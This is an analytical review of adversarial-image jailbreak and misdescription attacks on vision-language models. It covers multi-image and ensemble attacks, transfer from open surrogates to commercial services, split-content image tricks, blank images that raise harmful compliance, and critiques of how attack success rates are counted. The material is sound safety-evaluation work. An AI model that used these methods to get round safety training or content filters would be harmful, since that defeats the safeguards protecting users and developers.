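# Adversarial attacks that combine several images, and whether adversarial images transfer to commercial vision-language models

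## Adversarial images, open and closed models, and how success is counted

An adversarial image is an image altered by numerical optimisation to make a machine-learning model respond wrongly. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied these images since about 2013, at first mostly on image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list. Since 2023, much of the work has moved to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Many papers call them "multimodal large language models". GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are closed commercial VLMs, which means customers can send prompts and receive answers, but the developer keeps the parameters private. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and follow every step of the computation.

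A classifier can at worst give the wrong label, whereas a VLM can describe a picture wrongly or comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Many VLMs also accept several pictures in one prompt. This report covers whether several adversarial images achieve more than one, and whether an image that works on an open model also works on a closed one. Published success rates range from near zero to above 90%, and much of that variation comes from what the experimenters attempted and how they counted success.

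### How a VLM processes images

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. A connector (also "projector" or "adapter") converts those vectors into the form in which the third part, an ordinary language model, represents words. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the usual recipe: developers take a finished language model and a finished encoder such as CLIP, and train a connector between them. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, put the whole thing in one line:

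y = M([W·E(i), t])

Here i is the image, E the encoder, W the connector, t the text, M the language model and y the answer. The square brackets join the image vectors and text into one sequence. The language model therefore receives the image as vectors rather than pixels, in a position where words could have been. Some models add markers before and after these vectors to show where the image begins and ends.

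With two images, the encoder and connector normally process each one separately, and both sets of vectors go into the same sequence: y = M([W·E(i₁), W·E(i₂), t]). The language model then combines information from the two images through attention, the mechanism by which each position in the sequence draws on earlier positions. Attention lets a model answer questions such as "which of these two houses is older?", but it also lets an alteration to one image change how the model handles the other image or the question. We can only guess whether closed models use the same design, since their developers have mostly not published the details.

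*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports that the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open VLMs. Attacking the encoder alone therefore takes much less compute than attacking the complete model.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts from a picture x and looks for a change δ to its pixels. To do so the attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants. The problem is then:

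minimise L(x + δ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-4o describe one picture as another. They succeeded with 26% of images at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255. A difference in budget alone therefore makes two papers' success rates hard to compare.

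Some jailbreak experiments set no real budget for how much the pixels can change. Carlini and colleagues, for example, started from random noise and allowed changes of any size. An attacker needs to disguise the picture when planting it for an unsuspecting user to upload, but not when misusing a chatbot in their own browser.

The attacker finds δ using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a given pixel value rose slightly. The attacker computes the loss and its gradient, nudges the pixels to lower the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. In the attack by Zini and colleagues, the loss is the distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered picture and its vectors for a target picture. For a jailbreak, the loss usually measures how improbable a compliant answer is under the model. Carlini and colleagues optimised only for the opening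 words of the answer because they found that a model that began to comply tended to continue.

This works far better on pixels than on words, because a pixel's color can be changed slightly, while a word can only be swapped for a different one. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open language model, letting them change up to thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt. The attacks got the toxic output they wanted in at most 8% of cases. On MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two VLMs that use Vicuna as their language model, altered images produced it every time. The comparison favored images, which have many thousands of values to adjust, but a real attacker can adjust those values too.

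### Closed models, surrogates and transfer

Computing a gradient means working backwards from the loss through every layer of the network to the pixels, which requires the model's weights. An attack by someone who has the weights is called a white-box attack. A closed model takes a prompt and returns text without exposing its weights, so an attack on it is black-box, and the attacker can't compute the gradient that the loop above needs.

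Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, list two ways to attack a closed model without access to its gradients. The attacker can send the model many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its answers, which takes a large number of queries. Or the attacker can optimise the image on a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the target, and then send the finished image to the closed model. The attack transfers if it succeeds on a model that was not used in the optimisation. The method does not guarantee transfer, so it has to be measured.

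Networks trained on similar data with similar objectives tend to learn similar mappings from input to output, so an adversarial image made for one may also fool another. Image classifiers have long been known to be vulnerable to such transfer. For VLMs, the evidence for transfer varies with the attacker's goal.

### Misdescription and jailbreak

A misdescription attack makes the model describe the picture as something else. Zini and colleagues altered a photograph of a military tank, within a budget of about 13/255, so that the open VLM Granite-Vision described it as an ambulance. Causing a specific wrong description is much harder than causing any wrong description. In their white-box tests, attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded in 93% to 99.8% of cases. When the attack had to make the model describe a randomly chosen target picture instead, the success rate ranged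 from 1.6% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% for Granite-Vision.

A jailbreak image makes a model give answers that it would otherwise withhold or water down. In a mild example, Carlini and colleagues asked a VLM for a vile letter to a neighbour. It wrote a stiff but civil letter, but when the prompt included an adversarial image, it wrote a page of insults.

Getting a model to misdescribe an image does not also jailbreak it. A model that mistakes a tank for an ambulance will still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak image has to change how the language model handles the user's request.

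Li and colleagues reached their 95% misdescription rate on GPT-4o with images they had optimised only on three versions of CLIP. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Their jailbreak images worked on every model the team had optimised them against, but rarely worked on others unless the models were closely related. The two teams used different models, losses and judges, so their results are not a controlled comparison. Still, a high misdescription rate on a closed model is not evidence that jailbreak images would work on it.

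Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation based on the connector. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the intermediate results of one are a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the input harms both equally. A change made directly to the intermediate results that harms one network will usually have little effect on the other, because the rotation changes which direction is harmful. With H dimensions, the fraction of the effect that carries over is typically around √(2/πH), or about 1% for H = 4,096. They argue that an image affects the language model more like a change to intermediate results, because each connector translates images into vectors differently. They compared open VLMs after the connector and found no pair with similar representations of the same photographs. They studied only models with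 a separate encoder and connector. A misdescription attack may avoid much of this difficulty, though their experiments do not test this, because it depends on different encoders recognizing the same things as ambulances, which they must do to work well.

### Several images, or several models

"Multi-image attack" covers three procedures, and a success rate means something different in each.

In separate tries, the attacker uses several adversarial images one at a time, each in its own prompt, and counts a success if any of them works. MLAI, the attack of Hao and colleagues, does this with several versions of one image. The images can't reinforce one another because they are never in the same prompt, but using more of them still raises the success rate. If each image works with probability p, independently of the rest, then at least one of K works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so ten images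 with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance overall. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because versions of one image will often fail on the same requests.

Joint input puts several images into one prompt, where the language model can attend across them, so the images could interact. LAMP, for instance, alters some of the images in a prompt and leaves the others unchanged. To show that an interaction occurs, an experimenter has to compare the result with the same images sent one at a time, and with a prompt containing the same number of unaltered images, because a longer prompt might change the model's behavior by itself.

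Split-content attacks divide a meaning among several images so that no single image shows it. A harmless example is a rebus with pictures of rain and a bow, and a request to name the word they make. The method relies on the model's ability to combine what it has correctly recognised, so it needs no gradients or surrogate model. A filter that checks each image separately will detect the rain and the bow but miss the word they form.

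An ensemble attack uses several surrogate models to optimise one image, unlike an attack that combines several images. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised a single image against eight VLMs at once by summing their losses. Li and colleagues averaged over their three CLIP encoders, and their success rates fell by about 40% when they dropped the ensemble. Papers use the term "collaborative" in different senses. Hao and colleagues call their attack "collaborative" because it uses several images, while *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for combining features from surrogates that learned in different ways.

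### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of words or another language model. Each paper chooses its own judge and decides what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the denominator is usually the number of goals, such as requests the model should refuse, however many times the attacker tried for each. They write about text jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

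| What changes | Case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The same attack on GPT-4o, in Li and colleagues | 0.13 if all target keywords must match; 0.54 for over half; 0.82 for at least one; 0.95 by a general similarity score |
| The denominator | Plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, in Chouldechova and colleagues | 0.31 with one answer per request; 0.83 if any of 50 answers may count |
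| The unattacked rate | Plain requests with no attack, one answer each, in Chouldechova and colleagues | 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat; 0.52 for Vicuna 7B |

The judge's row concerns how much of the target picture must appear in GPT-4o's description for an attack to count as a success. By the strictest measure, GPT-4o described the target faithfully 13% of the time, far less often than a reader might assume from the "95%" figure. Judges also make plain errors. Carlini and colleagues searched answers for particular words, so they counted as a success a reply in which the model swore and immediately said it was joking.

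Such errors need not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, the expected reading is

ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models with a true rate of 0.5 each and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still come out at 0.46 and 0.60. For the higher figure, the judge would catch 90% of the successes and pass 30% of the failures.

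The two figures in the denominator row come from different experiments. The 0.31 is from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues got 0.83 on the same 160 requests, but with a different judge and more random sampling, so the number of answers probably explains most of the gap but may not explain all of it. They also re-examined a published claim that one text jailbreak beat another by 0.89 to 0.31, and found that the higher-scoring jailbreak had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once. The same mistake is easy to make when counting separate tries with adversarial images. A fair comparison uses an equal number of tries with one image, or with none.

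The unattacked rate is the success rate the judge gives when there is no attack. It is 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, so an attack that scores 0.60 has added 0.29 on the first model and only 0.08 on the second. The unattacked rates are this high partly because of the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in the study by Chu and colleagues clearly broke the provider's rules.

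Misdescription attacks can also appear to succeed by chance, since two unrelated photographs may share a keyword. Li and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, an older method, on GPT-4o, and at least one target keyword matched for 8% of images at each of three perturbation budgets, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Because quadrupling the budget did not raise the rate, the attack probably had no effect, and 8% may be the rate of chance matches. Zini and colleagues report no comparable check for their untargeted attacks. Their judge marked a success whenever it found that two descriptions differed in meaning, and it is unknown how often it would do so for two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph.

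## MLAI: several versions of one adversarial image

MLAI, short for Multi-Loss Adversarial Images, is a jailbreak attack that uses several altered versions of one picture. Hao and colleagues presented it in 2025 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and call its last step a "multi-image collaborative attack". They optimised the images with full access to the attacked models' weights. Averaged over thirteen kinds of request, the attack succeeded 77.75% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 82.80% on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA that they call LLaVA-2. The best older attack in their comparison reached 43.38% and 70.03%. They also tried the MiniGPT-4 images on three commercial models, where the attack succeeded less often.

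MLAI differs from older attacks in its starting picture, how it chooses images and how many it uses. Any of these differences could explain why it outperforms them, but only the number of images is relevant to whether several adversarial images work better than one.

### From one picture to a set

The attack starts with a picture that fits the topic of the request. Hao and colleagues sort requests into thirteen categories, such as fraud, hate speech and financial advice, and have the image generator DALL·E 3 draw a harmless scene for each. For fraud, it might be a business meeting. In one of their examples, an unrelated picture of a panda failed to jailbreak the model. In another, a picture that showed the danger openly also failed. They suggest that the model ignores an irrelevant picture and refuses when given an alarming one, but single examples can't establish either explanation.

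A cross-test gives better evidence that the topic matters. Hao and colleagues took images made for five categories and tried each group on requests from all five. On MiniGPT-4, the images made for illegal-activity requests succeeded with 70% of those requests, while images made for the other four categories succeeded with 24% to 62%. This reading assumes that the chart's two axis labels were swapped by mistake. As printed, images made for legal opinions would succeed with 84% of illegal-activity requests, more than the images made for those requests. Images made for illegal activity would also lower the success rate on legal-opinion requests to 42%, from 75% with no image. Switching the labels removes both oddities, and the matching images then do best in all five categories, as the paper concludes.

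Some of the effect comes from having any image in the prompt. On fraud and hate-speech requests, adding a blank image raised the success rate well above the text-only rate. An unrelated picture was little better than a blank one, and a matching picture had the highest success rate.

The optimisation then follows the usual pattern for jailbreak images. The target is a small set of harmful statements and compliant replies, paired with a batch of requests. Each pixel value can change by up to 32/255, twice the largest limit that Li and colleagues used in their misdescription attack on GPT-4o. The optimisation produces many intermediate images, each with its own loss.

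MLAI keeps several images whose losses lie in a range around the lowest, whereas an attacker would ordinarily keep only the lowest-loss image. Hao and colleagues chose this approach because they found that the lowest-loss image was often not the most successful. In their chart of success against loss, the lowest-loss image succeeded 52.36% of the time, and the highest success rate at any loss value was 68.64%. The paper doesn't name the model or the scenarios behind this chart. The 68.64% is also the highest of many points, selected after the results were known, so luck probably explains part of the 16-point difference, and an attacker who had to choose one image in advance should expect a lower success rate.

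### The flat-minimum argument

Hao and colleagues explain the finding with an idea from the study of how neural networks learn. If the loss is the height of a landscape and each possible image is a position in it, optimisation moves downhill until it reaches a low point, or minimum. Some minima are narrow pits and others are wide basins. When conditions change between optimisation and use, the landscape shifts a little. That shift can sharply raise the loss of an image in a narrow pit, but it hardly changes the loss of an image in a wide basin.

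Near a minimum, the loss after a shift of size s is roughly

L(s) ≈ L₀ + ½·h·s²

where L₀ is the loss at the minimum and h is the curvature, which is large for a pit and small for a basin. Take an invented case in which a pit has L₀ = 1.0 and h = 8, and a basin has L₀ = 1.2 and h = 1. Before any shift the image in the pit looks better. After a shift of 0.5 its loss is 2.0, against about 1.3 for the image in the basin.

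In MLAI the shift comes from the requests, because the attacker optimises the image on a small batch of requests and target replies, then uses it on others. To decide how many images to keep, Hao and colleagues fit a straight line to the losses on each side of the lowest one. If the lines are steep, they treat the minimum as sharp and keep more images, from a wider range, than if the lines are shallow.

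The argument is plausible, but fitted lines are a crude measure of flatness. An image has many thousands of pixel values, and the loss can be flat in one direction and steep in another. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) measures curvature through the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the adversarial image, which covers every pixel direction, as a line fitted to a few dozen losses can't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, warn that attacks which aim for flat regions still end up in places that are "flat-yet-sharp". *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization* (2024) adds that these attacks define flatness in different ways. All three papers study images that must transfer from one model to another, which involves a different kind of shift, so they give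 reason for caution about the measurement but don't test MLAI itself.

There is also a simpler explanation for why the image with the lowest loss might not work best. The loss measures how probable certain fixed sentences are, but the judge evaluates whatever the model writes, so an image could make those sentences very probable and still draw a poor answer. In the paper's opening example, a matching image with a loss of 1.68 drew mostly lawful advice, and one with a loss of 2.51 drew an answer that complied. Either explanation would account for that result. To tell them apart, one could compute the loss again on requests not used in the optimisation. If the flat-minimum argument is right, the image with the lowest loss during optimisation should no longer have the lowest loss on those requests. Hao and colleagues report no such test.

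### Success rates on the two open models

The test requests come from SafetyBench and AdvBench and fall into the thirteen categories. The headline rate is the average of the category rates, so each category counts equally, however many requests it contains.

Without any attack, MiniGPT-4 gives answers that the judge counts as successes for 68% to 90% of plain-text requests in five of the categories (political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions). These rates are high because of how the judge defines success. For legal, financial and health questions, it mainly checks whether the answer includes a disclaimer or risk warning, so answering a pension question without one can count as a success, though it is hardly a jailbreak. For the two political categories, it checks whether the model stays out of politics.

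The averages look different once one separates those five categories from the other eight, where the judge looks for illegal or unethical content:

| Model and attack | All 13 categories | 5 categories with high plain-text rates | Other 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, plain text | 33% | 79% | 4% |
| MiniGPT-4, best older attack | 43% | 88% | 16% |
| MiniGPT-4, MLAI | 78% | 97% | 66% |
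| LLaVA-2, plain text | 40% | 83% | 13% |
| LLaVA-2, best older attack | 70% | 97% | 53% |
| LLaVA-2, MLAI | 83% | 97% | 74% |

Without the five easy categories, MLAI's success rate on MiniGPT-4 falls from 78% to 66%, but its lead over the best older attack grows from 34 to 50 percentage points. On LLaVA-2, the lead grows from 13 to 21 points. Every method does well on the easy categories, so including them raises MLAI's success rate but narrows its lead.

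The older attack in these rows, by Liu and colleagues, combines a picture related to the request with words written into the image, without optimising pixels. The second comparison attack, by Qi and colleagues, optimises pixels, as MLAI does. On MiniGPT-4 it scored 14% over the eight harder categories, slightly worse than the first attack, so MLAI has a very large lead over an attack of its own type.

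The accuracy of these rates depends on the judge, which the paper describes in two different ways. The main text names Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human ratings of harmful answers. The appendix prints a rating prompt of the kind used with a general language model, with criteria that vary by category. The paper doesn't explain how the two are related or give an error rate for either.

### One run of the model for each image

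The word "collaborative" suggests that the images work on the model together. The formula for the attack in Hao and colleagues' preprint of November 2024 points the other way:

y* = Σₖ M([W·E(Iₖ), t])

Iₖ is the k-th image in the chosen range, t is the request, and E, W and M are the encoder, the connector and the language model. The sum is outside M, so the model runs once for each image with the same request, and the attacker collects the outputs. For joint input, all the images would have to appear inside the square brackets of a single run.

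Text answers can't be added up like numbers, so the most likely meaning is that the attacker collects the answers and counts a request as a success if any of them is harmful. Joining the answers into one text before judging it would give much the same result, because one harmful answer would usually be enough for the whole text to be judged harmful. Under either reading, MLAI makes separate attempts at the same request.

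Two other observations fit this reading. Hao and colleagues tried images with different losses on ten fraud requests and found that the requests an image succeeded with varied considerably from image to image. A set would then cover more requests than any single image, even if the images did not influence each other. The amount of computation also grew in proportion to the range of images, as it would with one run per image.

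The description of their defence is less clear. It refers to a filter that removes near-duplicates from an "input set" of images before they reach the model. That set could equally be several images in one prompt or a queue of images for separate runs. The abstract in the conference proceedings repeats the phrase "multi-image collaborative attacks", which doesn't settle the matter. Given the formula, separate runs is the better reading.

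MLAI's loss does not reward one image for helping another. An attack that depends on images sharing a prompt has to be designed for that purpose. *LAMP*, for example, trains altered images to influence the unaltered ones in the same prompt.

### How separate tries add up

If each of k images succeeds independently with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 26% and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%, which matches MLAI's average on MiniGPT-4. Five independent tries at a 26% success rate are therefore enough to reach that average, without any interaction between the images.

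Real requests differ in difficulty, and this makes the gain smaller. Let pᵢ be the chance of success on request i. The expected rate over n requests is then

P = (1/n)·Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Extra tries help a good deal with a request of middling difficulty. They do little for one that almost always succeeds and nothing for one that never does. Suppose that half the requests succeed with probability 0.6 and half never succeed. One try gives an average of 30%, the same as if every request had a 30% chance, but the two cases soon part:

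| Number of tries | Every request at 26% | Every request at 30% | Half at 60%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 59% | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 78% | 83% | 49% |
| 9 | 93% | 96% | 50% |

In the last column, almost all of the gain comes by the third try, and the rate never exceeds 50%, however many more tries are made. To predict the success rate of a set of images, one therefore needs to know both the success rate of a single image and how the successes are spread over the requests.

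It is optimistic to assume that MLAI's images fail independently. All the images for a topic start from the same picture and come from the same optimisation. Each stays within 32/255 of that picture, so no two can differ by more than 64/255 at any pixel. If they always failed together, a hundred images would do no better than one.

### How the rate changed with the number of images

Hao and colleagues measured how MLAI's success rate on MiniGPT-4 changed as they used more images, up to ten, in four of the thirteen categories. The rate rose steeply at first and then flattened. They write that it almost stopped growing at five images for illegal activity and hate speech, but kept growing until about nine for legal opinions and financial advice. The chart ends at ten images, so it gives very little evidence that the rate flattened at nine.

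The MLAI paper contradicts itself about which categories need more images. Its fitted slopes give illegal activity and hate speech sharp minima (1.41 and 1.29), and legal opinions and financial advice flat ones (0.55 and 0.72). Its description of the curves therefore implies that sharp minima need about five images and flat minima about nine. A few lines later, the paper concludes that flat minima need fewer images and sharp minima more. A different way of counting can't reconcile the two statements, because the horizontal axis of the chart is the number of images. The method is also based on the paper's conclusion, since it widens the range where the slopes are steep. After the rounding in the formula, illegal activity and hate speech would get a range twice as wide as the other two categories.

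The sentence describing the curves probably has the two pairs of categories reversed. Plain text already succeeds with 75% of legal-opinion requests and 84% of financial-advice requests, so those curves start near the top and should flatten early. Plain text succeeds less than 2% of the time for illegal activity and hate speech, so extra images could raise those rates much more.

Correcting the sentence wouldn't fix the argument about flatness, though. The two categories with flat minima are also two of the easy ones, and easy requests should need fewer tries whatever the shape of the loss. If each try succeeds 80% of the time, at least one of two independent tries will succeed 96% of the time. The experiment would have come out the same way if flatness had no effect, so it doesn't prove that flat minima are more robust, although Hao and colleagues write that it does. A better test would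 compare categories that are about equally hard but differ in how flat their minima are.

MLAI's success rate for illegal activity on MiniGPT-4 levels off at a final value of 70%. If every request were equally hard and the tries were independent, reaching 70% with five images would require a 21% chance of success per image, and the rate would rise to about 89% with nine images. A curve that stays near 70% means that one of the first few images works for some requests, while none of the images work for roughly three in ten. One would expect this pattern from trying similar images one after another.

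### Removing near-duplicate images

Hao and colleagues propose defending against MLAI with a filter that compares each incoming image with those it has already seen and discards any that is very similar. Because MLAI's images are all versions of one picture, few should get past the filter, leaving the attacker with a single image. The researchers report that the filter gave "a 22.99% reduction" in the average success rate on MiniGPT-4.

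This most likely means percentage points, because the paper gives its other differences in points with a per cent sign. For example, the 34.37% lead on MiniGPT-4 is 77.75 minus 43.38. A drop in points takes the rate from 77.75% to about 55%, close to the 52% of the lowest-loss image in the earlier chart. A relative drop would take it to about 60%.

Even at 55%, the attack succeeds more often than plain text, which averages 33% on the same model. The filter removes the benefit of extra images but not that of a single well-chosen, optimised image. Using fewer images would lower the success rate whether the model received them separately or together, so we can't tell from the drop whether the images have a combined effect.

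Hao and colleagues tested the filter only against the original form of MLAI, whose images are easy to match with one another, and not against a set of images with different starting pictures. They also don't report how often the filter would discard ordinary uploads, such as several photographs of the same room or neighbouring frames of a video. If the images arrive in separate prompts, the filter also has to store earlier ones, which a service that keeps no record between conversations couldn't do.

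### The missing comparison with an equal number of tries

The 23-point drop doesn't isolate the benefit of using different images, because it compares several tries with roughly one, and more tries raise the success rate of almost any attack. To test whether the variety helps, one could send a single good image as many times as MLAI sends different ones, sample a new answer each time, and count a success if any answer is harmful. Hao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

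Allowing repeated tries with a single image could change the comparison a great deal, as the 50-answer test by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests. MLAI's lowest-loss image succeeds 52.36% of the time. If that figure is an average over the same categories on MiniGPT-4, two independent tries at that rate would succeed 77% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate MLAI achieves with its whole set. Repeated answers to the same image won't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but finding out by how much would require running the experiment. If the model always gives its most probable answer, repeating the image changes nothing, and the fair comparison would use copies of the image with a little random noise added.

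A fair comparison would also give the older attacks several tries per request, but the paper doesn't mention giving them more than one. Over the eight harder categories on MiniGPT-4, the best older attack succeeded 16% of the time. Five independent tries at its rate in each category would average 55%, compared with MLAI's 66%. On LLaVA-2, two independent tries would raise its success rate from 53% to 76%, slightly above MLAI's 74%. These estimates are optimistic for the older attack, yet MLAI still leads on MiniGPT-4, which suggests that its matching pictures and optimisation contribute something there. On LLaVA-2, the number of tries could account for MLAI's whole lead.

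Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless answers as successes. If the model gives five harmless answers to a request and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will record a success 23% of the time. The plain-text rate of 4% in the harder categories is therefore too low a baseline for an attack that collects several answers. The attack should be compared with plain text that gets the same number of answers and is scored by the same judge.

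## MLAI on Gemini, ChatGLM and Qwen

Hao and colleagues also tested MLAI on Google's Gemini, Zhipu AI's ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen, all commercial services. They claim "considerable transferability" and success rates of "up to 60.11%" in their abstract. The 60.11% figure is the highest of nine rates and appears to come from at most 60 requests. The test lacked the controls needed to tell whether the optimised pixels transferred, or whether using several images helped.

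### The test and its results

Hao and colleagues had no access to the services' weights, so they used images they had optimised on MiniGPT-4. They chose 60 requests from the three categories they considered most harmful: illegal activity, malware generation and physical harm. None of these three is among the five categories where plain text already had a high success rate on the open models.

| Category | Gemini | ChatGLM | Qwen | Mean of the three | MiniGPT-4 (white-box) |
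|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 49.59% | 60.11% | 54.97% | 54.89% | 70.24% |
| Malware generation | 39.84% | 42.56% | 45.28% | 42.56% | 50.28% |
| Physical harm | 43.35% | 45.62% | 48.46% | 45.81% | 72.02% |
| Mean | 44.26% | 49.43% | 49.57% | 47.75% | 64.18% |

The mean of the nine commercial rates is 47.75%, 16.43 points below the MiniGPT-4 mean for the same categories. Hao and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had stronger defences and different architectures, but they didn't test either explanation. The drop also varies by topic, from about 8 points for malware to 26 for physical harm.

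The paper doesn't give the model versions, the test dates or the means of access. The version alone can make a large difference. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 95% of the requests made with a jailbreak called Visual Roleplay, while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 29.5%.

How researchers access a model matters because a service can block a request before the model answers it. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with pictures containing patches of random noise, and the provider's interface blocked all of them. A success rate on a commercial service therefore reflects its filters as well as its model, and a chat website may use different filters from a developer interface.

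### How far chance could move the figures

Hao and colleagues write that they used "60 related queries to attack each model". The more natural reading is 60 requests in total, or 20 per category if they divided them evenly, but it could mean 60 per category. A 60% success rate in a cell of the table would have a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula) of about 39% to 78% with 20 requests, or about 47% to 71% with 60.

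Picking the highest of nine rates also biases the result upward. If the attack had the same true success rate, 47.75%, in every cell and the cells were independent, the highest of the nine observed rates would average about 57% with 60 requests per cell and about 64% with 20. A top rate of 60.11% is therefore unsurprising even if the attack works equally well in every cell.

The topic may still affect the rate, since illegal activity has the highest rate and malware the lowest on all three services. But if each service received the same requests and images, the three results aren't independent evidence, because one group of unusually easy requests could produce the same ranking on all three.

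### What the percentages average

The paper defines the success rate as the number of successes divided by the number of requests, but none of the nine rates in its table can be a number of successes out of 60. The reported 60.11%, for example, falls between the rates for 36 successes (60.00%) and 37 (61.67%). The smallest number of attempts that can give 60.11% is 178, with 107 successes. Averaging repeated runs of the same 60 requests would take at least fifteen runs to give 60.11%, and fifteen runs couldn't also give the 49.59% reported for Gemini.

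Hao and colleagues may have counted every answer separately. MLAI uses several images for each request, so 20 or 60 requests could produce hundreds of answers. They may also have averaged numerical scores from the judge instead of counting yes-or-no verdicts. The paper doesn't explain the figures or give enough information to determine how they were calculated.

If a request counted as a success whenever any of its images worked, the 60.11% includes the advantage of extra tries. If the figure is instead the share of all answers that the judge marked as harmful, it measures the average performance of a single image, and the table doesn't show the benefit of having several images to choose from.

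Counting more answers would narrow the confidence intervals, but perhaps not by much, because answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If every image gave the same result on a given request, hundreds of answers would contain no more information than one answer to each of the 20 or 60 requests.

### The missing controls

Hao and colleagues report no results on the commercial models for plain text, for a blank image, for the starting picture before optimisation or for a single adversarial image. With those four rates, one could split MLAI's total gain over plain text into parts:

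R_set − R_text = (R_blank − R_text) + (R_start − R_blank) + (R_one − R_start) + (R_set − R_one)

Each R is a success rate, and R_set is the rate for the full set of images. The four differences on the right measure the effects of having any image, what the picture shows, the optimised pixels, and using several adversarial images. For a fair comparison, the single image would need as many tries as the set. The paper reports only R_set of these five rates for the commercial models.

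The blank image is an important control because, on the open models, it raised the success rate well above the plain-text rate. Hao and colleagues think this happens because the language model's safety training didn't cover prompts with images.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the pictures in that experiment, including the matching ones that did best, were optimised first. The phrase "simply adding a blank image" suggests they weren't. But the caption calls them "initial images", and an earlier passage cites the experiment as evidence that matching pictures improve gradient-based attacks. If the pictures weren't optimised, a matching picture was already very effective unaltered, so optimisation accounts for less of the attack's success. If they were, the experiment didn't test any ordinary images, and its "blank" result is for an adversarial image that started out blank.

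In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran clearer comparisons on two commercial models. They sent each of 750 harmful requests as plain text, with a blank image, and with an ordinary photograph, found by web search, that matched the harmful part of the request. They judged the responses with Beaver-dam-7B, the judge that the MLAI paper names in its main text. Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five other models, without an image and with an unrelated photograph. The first two rows below come from the 2024 experiment and the other five from the 2026 one.

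| Model | No image | Blank or unrelated image | Ordinary harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00% | 23.33% | 30.67% |
| GPT-4V | 4.80% | 3.87% | 7.20% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | – |

Adding a blank image raised the attack success rate on Gemini Pro Vision from zero to between 5% (self-harm) and 43% (financial crime). The exact zero is a little suspicious, because the text model Gemini Pro scored 7.5% on the same requests. Perhaps the vision model didn't give usable answers to prompts without images. But the overall success rate with a blank image was still three times Gemini Pro's 7.5%.

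An ordinary harmful photograph raised the success rate on Gemini Pro Vision to about 31%. At that rate, two independent tries would succeed at least once 52% of the time, above MLAI's 44% mean on Gemini. A few tries with ordinary pictures could therefore plausibly produce a rate like MLAI's. This doesn't prove that MLAI's optimised pixels had no effect, because the two experiments used different requests and perhaps different versions of Gemini, and real tries aren't fully independent.

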